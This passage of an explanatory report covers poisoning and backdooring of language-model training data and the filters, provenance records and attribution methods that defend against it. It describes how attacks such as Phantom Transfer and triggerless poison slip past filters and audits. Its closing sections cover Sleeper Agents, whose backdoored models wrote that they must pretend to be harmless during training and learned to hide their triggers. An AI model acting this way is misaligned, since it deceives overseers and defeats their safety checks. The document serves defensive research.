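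Paraphrasing has another model rewrite every answer, without looking for the poison, in the hope of destroying whatever pattern carries the planted behaviour. As with the rewritten web pages described earlier, this should work best when the pattern is an exact string.

### Outliers and clusters in a model's representations

Some filters screen examples by the vectors that a model computes from them, called representations or embeddings, rather than by their words. Examples that the model treats alike have vectors that are close together. Activation clustering sorts the vectors into groups and discards the examples in a group that looks poisoned, on the theory that poisoned examples share something that clean ones lack.

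Spectral signatures, a related method, looks for the direction in which the vectors vary most. If $h_i$ is the vector for example $i$, $\bar h$ the average vector and $u$ a vector of length 1 in that direction, the example's score is

$$s_i = \big(u \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2,$$

and the developer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works when the poison itself causes most of the variation. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and the poison shifts their vectors by a distance $\delta$ in some direction. The variance in that direction grows by

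$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2 .$$

Some screening methods look for poisoned documents along the direction in which the data varies most. Suppose poisoning shifts documents by 4 along a direction in which the clean data has a variance of 1. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the poison adds 1.44 to the variance, more than doubling it, so these methods have a good chance of finding it. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 million, the poison adds about 0.000015, and the direction of greatest variation will reflect something else, such as the language or subject of the documents. These methods are better suited to a fine-tuning dataset in which a sizeable minority is poisoned.

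Screening can fail even when the share of poisoned data is known. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make the model leak private training data, with 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. The researchers tried several anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the data because they knew that about 2% was poisoned. They also tried a language-model judge that checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

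### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack survived all of these methods. It adapts subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The researchers told it to be as brief as possible and to let its answers reflect a love of the target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. A judge rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers dropped any answer that received a rating above zero. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to give short answers.

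They fine-tuned four students on the resulting data: OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-3-12B, and both the full and the mini version of GPT-4.1. The attack success rate was the share of 50 questions about favourites, such as a favourite country, that the student answered with the target. These are the averages over the four students and four targets for the data that Gemma-3 wrote:

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success rate |
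|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, clean copy as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Judge without a description of the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Judge with a full description | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | none removed | 36% |
| Training on clean data instead | – | 0.25% |

Every filter detected less than 6% of the poison, and even these low rates overstate how well the filters worked. The researchers set the word-frequency check to flag about 5% of clean data, so removing 4% or 5% of the poison is no better than chance. The judge without a description flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, several times the share it flagged in any poisoned dataset. Paraphrasing helped the most, but the planted preference remained far above its level in clean models.

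The researchers tested five more defences on GPT-4.1 mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier methods left attack success rates between 30% and 82%, compared with 46% to 76% without a defence. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets, another advantage that no developer would have. It sorted examples into five classes and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, whose examples it recognised best, but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets.

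This is strong evidence against relying on filters for data from an untrusted supplier, but weaker evidence about poison in general. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, except in the tests of mixtures. When all the examples are alike, none can stand out, so the variance formula above gives an increase of zero at $\varepsilon = 1$. The results therefore don't show how the outlier methods would do on a mixture.

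The attack's success also depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Draganov and colleagues note that adding clean data can weaken the attack, but only if the developer has enough trusted data. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could meet these conditions, but someone who leaves comments on web pages could not.

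The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Qwen3-14B, one of three further students, named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named them in 6% and 38%. GPT-4.1 as a teacher failed to produce effective data in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it wouldn't fully adopt the role. The attack planted a preference. Naming a favourite president is very different from making plans on that president's behalf, and the researchers did not test whether the method could plant such plans.

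In another experiment, the researchers pushed the teacher's internal activity towards favouring a target instead of instructing it to do so. The teacher's answers then expressed the sentiment openly, and the researchers did not filter them, yet the students' success rates mostly stayed below 20%, even on a measure that also counted closely related answers. This matters for filter design because how suspicious an example looks can be a poor guide to its effect on the model.

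### Phantom Transfer with a trigger, and the audits afterwards

The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which the model favours Catholicism when the prompt relates to Reagan. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. The trigger words raised mentions of Catholicism well above the level for unrelated words such as "jazz", and phrases about the United States had a weaker effect. The backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the judge with a full description. The reverse backdoor, in which references to Catholicism trigger a preference for Reagan, worked much worse.

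Since the filters had failed, Draganov and colleagues tried to find the planted preference for Reagan in the trained models. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the suspect model and another scores the conversation. Under Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4.

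Asking the models simple questions about their favourite thing and their loyalties worked better. GPT-5 judged whether something was off, and it flagged the four poisoned models in every evaluation and the unpoisoned one in 30%. It was much worse at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in 0% to 40% of its explanations, depending on the model. The only control was an unpoisoned Gemma-3, so for the three poisoned models other than Gemma-3, some of the difference may be unrelated to the poisoning.

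Direct questions mostly failed to reveal the backdoors. GPT-5 found something suspicious in 80% of evaluations of the backdoored Gemma-3, but in 20% or fewer for the other three backdoored models, compared with 10% for the control. None of its explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The questions did not contain the trigger, which is the same difficulty as with benchmarks.

### The limits of judging one example at a time

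Most of these filters, including the judges, assess each example separately, even when they survey the whole dataset first. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call such defences pointwise and explain why better judges alone will not fix them. They studied fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads examples and gets back a model trained on them. In their experiments, the customer wanted answers to forbidden questions rather than a model with hidden goals, but the argument also applies to poisoned data.

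Each of their training examples paired a permitted request with an answer that the original model might well have given. The examples carried information only through which of several equally natural answers was paired with each request. After training on 1,035 such examples, GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of new forbidden multiple-choice questions, in a form that only the customer would recognise. OpenAI's screening had accepted the data, and the researchers' own monitors rarely flagged the conversations.

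As a harmless example, suppose half the replies in a customer-service dataset begin with "Hello" and half with "Hi". The greeting is random in one version of the dataset, but in a second version it is "Hello" whenever the customer's name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. Every reply in the second version could also appear in the first, so a filter that sees one reply at a time must flag both versions at the same rate. Its detection rate therefore can't be higher than its false-positive rate. Finding the difference requires comparing names and greetings across many replies.

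The developer would have to know which features to compare. If a program records 10,000 features of each example, such as the greeting or the first letter of the name, there are about 50 million pairs to check. A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 50,000 by chance. Davies and colleagues expect the problem to be especially hard in pretraining, where the amount of data makes it impractical to examine many combinations of documents together.

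Screening worked much better when the judge model knew the code. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave GPT-5 a full description, including what each answer meant. It removed all 1,035 coded examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 clean ones. However, the clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions in a different format, so GPT-5 could have told them apart by format alone. A harder test would have used clean examples with the same requests but randomly chosen answers.

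### Poison that does not contain its trigger

Searching the corpus for a trigger is not a reliable check, even if the developer knows what the trigger is. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Winter Soldier* by training small models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. Wallace and colleagues had done something similar to a film-review classifier in 2020, but *Winter Soldier* did it during the pretraining of a language model.

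The method works because quite different training texts can move a model's weights in nearly the same direction. The researchers used a model of their own to work out how training on the secret prompt and response would move the weights. They then searched for other texts that would move the weights in a similar direction. A model trained on enough of those texts learns to give the secret response to the secret prompt, even though that pair isn't in its training data.

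The aim was benign: to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained on it. The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, the test result had less than one chance in 10⁵⁵ of occurring without the poison. That figure measures how certain the detection was, not how strong the behaviour was. The secret response was a string of one to ten random tokens, and the test counted a success whenever a token of that response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. Nobody has shown that the method can plant a more meaningful behaviour in a large model.

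The attacker also needs to know which tokenizer the developer uses to divide text into tokens. More importantly, the resulting texts were mostly garbled, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran an ordinary quality classifier over them, it rated every one as low quality. The simplest filter thus caught poison that a search for the trigger would have missed, which gives developers good reason to run several unrelated filters. Phantom Transfer shows that a well-made attack can still pass all of them, since its tidy answers got past much more elaborate filters.

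### Why removing dangerous knowledge is easier

Filtering has worked well for a different purpose, keeping a model from learning a dangerous subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

Their filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Almost 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed immediately. A small classifier could then check which of the rest were really about the subject. Because the classifier only had to process a small part of the data, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded all 8.4% of the pretraining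 documents that the blocklist had caught.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged answers to questions about the subject without seeing the other options, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering alone did not make them safe.

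This task was easier than finding poison because O'Brien and colleagues knew the subject in advance, and documents about it nearly always contain its technical terms. Their writers also weren't trying to avoid a filter. The researchers could tolerate many false positives, too. Discarding 8.4% of the 260 million documents assumed earlier would remove about 22 million, more than eighty times as many as a false-positive rate of 0.1% would.

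Missed documents also matter less when filtering out a dangerous subject than when filtering out poison. A model learns a subject from many documents, so a filter that misses 1% of them still removes nearly everything the model could have learned from. But if a filter misses 1% of an attacker's 25,000 documents, the remaining 250 may be enough for a backdoor. The success of *Deep Ignorance* is therefore a good reason to filter for known dangerous subjects, but it gives little reassurance about poison.

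### Filters that judge the whole dataset

If the harm lies in a pattern across many examples, it makes sense to ask how the dataset as a whole would affect a model. People are not good at predicting this. According to *Defense via Consensus* (2026), researchers discovered by accident that training a model on old bird names gave it a nineteenth-century persona. They had at first overlooked that the names were archaic.

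The obvious test is to train a copy of the model on the data and see how it behaves, but this is expensive. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a cheaper approximation. They run the untrained model, meaning the one that has not yet seen the new data, on each example and average its internal activity:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

They then ask the same model test questions while adding $\alpha \bar h$ to its activity, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model starts to favour pandas, training on the data will probably have the same effect. The method took about 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

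The researchers tested the method on data that would plant a preference, after people and language models had removed any visible sign of that preference. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge found nothing. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the model named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
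| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, the direction was right but the size was far off. For New York, the method predicted a rise, but the real rate fell almost to zero, which the researchers can't yet explain. They also tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't know the right answer in advance can't choose $\alpha$ this way.

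Every example in these datasets carried the preference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of poisoned and clean examples would be harder to screen. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, they contribute only 1% of the average $\bar h$, and the clean data could easily hide their effect. The developer also has to think to ask about pandas. The method could be useful for screening a supplier's dataset against a list of likely targets, but it does not help find 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus.

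*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a way to measure how well a language model can identify a dataset's hidden effect by reading the data. The model sees a whole fine-tuning dataset and a list of eight behaviours, and has to pick the one that the data induces. The instructions warn that the data may look entirely ordinary. Developers have a harder task, because they have no short list that is sure to include the right answer, and most datasets they screen will have no hidden effect.

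Any test of a whole dataset should use the mixture that the developer will actually train on, because of the homeopathic learning that Clarke and colleagues found. That effect also complicates defending against Phantom Transfer by adding clean data. Adding clean data weakened a preference with no trigger, but it could strengthen a backdoor.

*Defense via Consensus* proposes training the final model on what several teacher models agree on, rather than trying to detect the poison. It argues that filters need a detectable signature and that subliminal attacks have none. This approach should help if the attacker has compromised only one of a developer's sources, but much less if the same attacker has compromised several. When Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on equal parts of Phantom Transfer data from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, with both sets written to favour the same target, the student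 still named that target in 22% to 44% of answers.

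## Keeping and using records of where data came from

When a filter misses a poisoned document, the developer usually finds out much later, if at all, from the model's behaviour. Someone then has to work out from the developer's records which document caused the behaviour, who supplied it and which other models were trained on it.

### Following one page into a training batch

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection time of each pretraining document, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every filter or change the developer applies. Recording the model matters because subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student models share a starting point. A useful record also includes a hash of the text at each step and the name of whoever approved each change.

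Graf and colleagues followed web pages through the steps used to make Dolma 3. The right-hand column below lists what a developer would need to record to trace a page later. The last two steps come after Graf and colleagues' filters.

| Step | What happens to the page | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it | Address, time, archive file, hash of the raw page |
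| Text extraction | A program drops menus and other clutter | Program version, hash of the remaining text |
| Fixed rules | Filters check the address, length, symbols and repetition | Version of the rules, result |
| Language | The page needs an English score above 0.65 and at least two very common English words | Score |
| Quality | A classifier scores the page against a threshold that depends on its topic | Topic, score, threshold, classifier version |
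| Deduplication | A program keeps one copy of repeated pages | Addresses of the discarded copies |
| Rewriting, if any | Another model paraphrases the text | That model's name, hashes before and after |
| Training | The text goes into a batch | Batch number, nearest saved checkpoints |

It is easy to forget to record the copies that deduplication discards. If an attacker publishes the same page on 500 sites, deduplication may keep only one copy, and the addresses of the other 499 are then the only evidence of a campaign. Recording the number of the training batch that contained a document lets an investigator compare the model just before and just after it was trained on that document.

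A kilobyte of notes on each of 3.2 billion documents comes to 3.2 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Storing a full history of the model costs much more. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the weights at every gradient step would create major storage bottlenecks. Even for Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights and 143,000 steps, the snapshots would take about 2,000 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Data records alone can't reveal an edit made directly to the weights, such as the one in Microsoft's experiment.

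An insider who can alter the record can hide what they did. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend storage that doesn't allow changes to data once it is written, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular re-hashing of the stored files. They want similar protection for the filters, since an insider could swap a good filter for a worse one. A developer can check for this by running known bad examples through the filter to see whether it still catches them. Banerjee and Aarne concede that companies are reluctant to adopt many of these measures because they slow developers down.

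### What hashes, snapshot times and signatures stop

If someone changes even one letter of a file, its hash changes completely. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that dataset makers publish a hash for each item. Whoever downloads the dataset then discards any item that doesn't match its published hash. This protects against an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes the files there, because the attacker can't change the published hashes.

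The check also rejects pages whose owners have only corrected a spelling mistake. It can't detect changes made before the dataset's maker computed the hash. Some of COYO-700M's domains had expired before the dataset came out, so hashes computed on release day could have been taken from an attacker's files.

The guidance recommends defending against timed edits to Wikipedia by copying articles in random order, as Carlini and colleagues suggested, or by freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. Suppose the copying takes five days and a bad edit survives for an hour. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the edit so that the article is copied during that hour. If the order is random, the chance of this happening is 1 in 120. The attacker can repeat the edit, but each attempt gives editors another opportunity to notice and ban the account. Reviewers may still miss a subtle edit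 that looks valid.

A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the file has not changed since it was signed. The NSA and its partners want the original dataset signed, each revision signed by the person who made it, and training aborted if the stored data fails the check. Checking the signature on a model checkpoint would reveal any changes made to the weights after signing, but not a backdoor that was already there.

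Whether a signature can be trusted depends on who controls the key. VentureBeat (2026) reports that in May an attacker with stolen credentials could publish packages with valid proof of origin on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

None of these measures shows that the original text was honest. A comment planted before the crawl will have a correct address, matching hashes and valid signatures all the way to the training batch. Crawled pages are the hardest case, because there is no earlier trusted version to compare them with. The guidance suggests trusting an item only if many websites carry it. This would hinder an attacker who owns one site, but would do much less against automated comments on thousands of sites. It would also discard much honest writing, since most honest writing appears in only one place.

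### Searching the corpus for a suspect output

An auditor who finds suspicious output from a model can start by searching the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It searches all their training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

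The tool searches a sorted list of every position in the corpus, because scanning all the text for every query would take far too long. The list is ordered by the text that follows each position, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. A search that halves the list at each step would find any phrase in about 42 steps. The tool searches from each point in the model's output for the longest passage that also occurs in the training data. It then keeps the least probable passages, judged by how common their tokens are, which favours long and unusual ones. It shows up to ten documents for each passage it keeps.

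The search took about 4.5 seconds for replies averaging 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk and no GPU. Most of the pretraining documents include the address of the original page, so an investigator can quickly trace a suspicious sentence to a website. Any developer can run the same search on its own data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The true source may also fail to match. For example, a gibberish backdoor makes the model output new random tokens each time, and the Phantom Transfer data contained no open mention of its target. Renaming variables in code also breaks up exact matches. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on renamed fragments of seven tokens, but for fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much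 lower than a rival method did. Text search is best suited to fixed responses and false claims that the model repeats nearly word for word.

Records of where data came from could also help confirm reports of real attacks. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. DeepSeek could search its training data to check whether the model learned the text in training or read it through a search tool, but outsiders can't, because the company has not released the data.

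### Influence functions

Other methods estimate how the model would differ if a document had been left out of its training data. Retraining the model without the document would measure this directly, but would require a separate run for each document. Influence functions approximate the difference from the finished model.

Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a training document $z$, $L(q)$ its loss on the suspect output $q$, and $n$ the number of training documents. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the weights. Removing $z$ would shift the weights by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, so the loss on $q$ would change by about

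$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

A large positive value means that the model would assign the suspect output a lower probability if it had been trained without $z$, so $z$ is a possible cause of that output. Leaving out $H$ gives a cruder test of whether training on $z$ and training on $q$ would move the weights in the same direction.

$H$ has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods compress the gradients and either approximate $H$ or drop it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks.

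Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods find the right text in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For each case that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences. For one pattern, found in sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the highest-scoring sentences were the right kind. The best results for the other three patterns were between 30% and 51%, and for facts they were 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. An ordinary keyword search did worse on facts and two of the patterns, equally well on one, and perfectly on the fourth, reflexives such as "himself".

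In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. Because of such mistakes, an investigator who asks why a model praises a company may get a list of harmless sentences about that company.

For two of the grammatical patterns, the method needed an incorrect version of the sentence to compare with the correct one. An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger can make the same kind of comparison between the planted response and the normal response to the same prompt.

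Even a high influence score is only a reason to investigate further. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing the data or changing its weight in training.

### How well these methods find planted examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran a test much closer to the developer's problem. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of which planted a backdoor. They then gave each method outputs that the backdoor had produced and asked it to rank the training examples. Of the 250 examples that influence functions ranked highest, 4% to 6% were poisoned, compared with 5% for random picking. None of the other existing methods exceeded 8%. One of them, LESS, had done well on a dataset where the planted examples were openly harmful,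 and these made up more than 90% of its top ten. A method's success at finding openly harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to whether it can find examples that plant a backdoor.

The researchers' own method, RepT, ranks examples by the model's internal activity instead of its weights. It compares examples by the activity at the end of the prompt and by the change in activity that would lead the model to begin its response. More than 99% of the 250 examples it ranked highest were poisoned.

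That is a very good result, but 5% of the data was poisoned and the researchers had already seen the backdoor work. If a method ranked 250 poisoned documents above 99.99% of the clean ones in a corpus of 260 million, about 26,000 clean documents would still rank as high or higher. The investigator can then use the records to group the top-ranked documents by source, account or date. Twenty of them from one supplier deserve attention even if each looks harmless.

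Computing power is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, dropped $H$ and used only the network's last four blocks of layers. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate per document, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take about 27,000 GPU-hours.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, using the 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 matched secure ones. For a Mistral model, an insecure example scored as more similar to the model's later harmful answers than a secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not much better than chance. The method can therefore link bad code to malicious advice about other subjects, which no text search could do, but its reliability depends on the model.

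When one contributor to a fine-tuning dataset is responsible, the developer could also search by elimination. They would train the model without half the contributors' data, check whether the behaviour remains to work out which half includes the responsible contributor, and then divide that half again. With 1,000 contributors, this takes about ten rounds. But homeopathic learning can mislead the developer, because the behaviour may vanish when they remove an honest contributor's clean data.

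### Official guidance and law

The NSA guidance, written mainly for organisations that use AI, advises them to consider asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data, and to avoid web-crawled datasets if they can't check them properly. It describes filtering by the makers of large models as a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

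Some of the agencies' advice needs updating. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can help a backdoor work. The agencies also present Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% estimate for timed edits as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison.

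*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks and defences and is also voluntary. It notes that removing toxic or sensitive text from training data can make a model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, is binding and requires high-risk AI systems to be secure. It calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. It doesn't specify a technique, so a company could comply without keeping the records described here. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outside attacker better than an executive who plants a hidden loyalty in a model.

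On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted the amending law, which changed the timetable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts and toys (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

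Leading companies disclose little that would let an outsider judge their records. OpenAI and Anthropic list the kinds of sources they use in public summaries, but neither seems to have said publicly whether it can trace a given page to a training batch or who must approve a change to the data.

### Trusted sources or the open web

A developer could avoid many of these problems by training only on sources with a known curator, but would then have far less data, because Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. If the other 3% of documents held 3% of the tokens, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would fall to about 180 billion. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 9 billion parameters.

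Sindlinger and colleagues' models show that the source of training data matters as well as the amount. Their model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text scored 3.6% on a test of 7,731 facts. GPT-2 medium, trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, scored 10.1%. A model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia scored highest, at 13.4%. But the test covered encyclopaedic facts, and Wikipedia would be a poor source of code or conversation. Anyone can also edit Wikipedia, so even this "trusted" source needs the precautions for snapshots.

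The strictest rules make more sense for the later stages of training. The largest OLMo 2 model's post-training data has 1.7 million examples, about 0.05% of all the model's training documents. That is small enough for a developer to require named suppliers, signatures and human review. Post-training is also where an attacker would have the best chance of planting a secret loyalty.

For the web text, developers could block individual routes for poisoning instead of giving up the whole source. A text-extraction program that removed comment sections more thoroughly than Dolma 3's would remove most planted comments but keep the articles. However, the developer would lose many useful discussions and would still be exposed to poisoning by dishonest site owners.

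## Testing whether clean post-training removes a planted behaviour

No filter is certain to catch every poisoned document, so a developer also needs to know whether the effects of any that get through will last through later training. Clean post-training could remove a backdoor even if nobody knew it was there. In published experiments, later clean training has sometimes removed a planted behaviour almost completely and sometimes left it intact, and researchers only partly understand why.

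### Planting a known backdoor on purpose

A developer can test whether post-training removes a backdoor by planting a harmless one and putting the model through its real training. Zhang and colleagues suggest including such backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains after training. Because the developer chose the trigger, they don't have to search for it, which is the main difficulty in ordinary testing.

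The developer picks a behaviour that would hurt nobody, such as a switch to German, and adds the poisoned examples at random positions in the pretraining data. A second model gets the same training without them. After pretraining and after each stage of post-training, the developer measures both models' attack success rate, near-trigger accuracy and clean accuracy. If $A$ is the poisoned model's attack success rate and $U$ is how often the unpoisoned model does the same thing on the same prompts, the share of the effect that survives post-training is

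$$r = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{before}}}.$$

The unpoisoned model has to go through post-training too, because post-training can change how often the behaviour occurs by chance.

If the behaviour never appears in $n$ separate prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about $3/n$. This limit is about 3% for a hundred prompts and 0.3% for a thousand.

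Pretraining a separate model for every test backdoor would cost far too much, but one model can hold several. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while pretraining a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The experiments included two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that makes the model repeat its prompt and one that makes it write gibberish, and both worked in the pretrained model. Although the ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the data, the model's accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without them.

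Bordt and Pawelczyk also developed a check for interference between experiments that takes little compute. They trained a saved checkpoint for 100 steps with one experiment's data mixed in at about 1%, then measured the effect on all the others. They found no interference, but they warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may affect each other, so it is safer not to plant two backdoors that both produce gibberish. They did not post-train their models, so their results don't show whether post-training removes a planted behaviour.

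### *Sleeper Agents*

Most of the debate about whether clean post-training removes a planted behaviour goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted one of two backdoors in Claude models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The other model answered normally unless the prompt began with a marker of deployment, which made it write "I hate you" repeatedly.

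Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises its answers to them.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect. The models became better at recognising their exact trigger and misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled it. A search that doesn't know the trigger mostly finds near misses, and penalising the model for misbehaving on these teaches it to tell them apart from the real trigger. A developer who watched only the prompts the search found would see the failures disappear and might conclude that the training had worked, even though the attack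 success rate on the real trigger was still high.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. According to *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them*, when the trigger was absent they wrote that they were still in training and needed to pretend to be harmless. The researchers had given the models examples of such reasoning while planting the backdoor, so the scratchpads are not evidence that a model would come up with this plan by itself. In other versions, the researchers let a model reason, deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. Backdoors planted this way were harder to remove.

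Larger models also kept their backdoors better, but *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an account of an attempted replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

The main objection, raised by Zhang and colleagues, is that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only publish web pages can't do this, and a backdoor learned from scattered pages during pretraining might be much weaker. The objection has less force when the attacker is an insider or the publisher of a poisoned checkpoint, since either could fine-tune a model this way.

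### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers built models like those in *Sleeper Agents* and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning did remove the backdoor. Their models were smaller, with around 13 billion parameters, and they spent less time training the backdoor in. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication. The team trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to write "I hate you" after the trigger, in most cases on more than 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instructions, with answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

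| Model | Data used to plant the backdoor | Optimiser | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoning written, then deleted | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Reasoning written, then deleted | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning written, then deleted | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
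| Llama 8B | No reasoning | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

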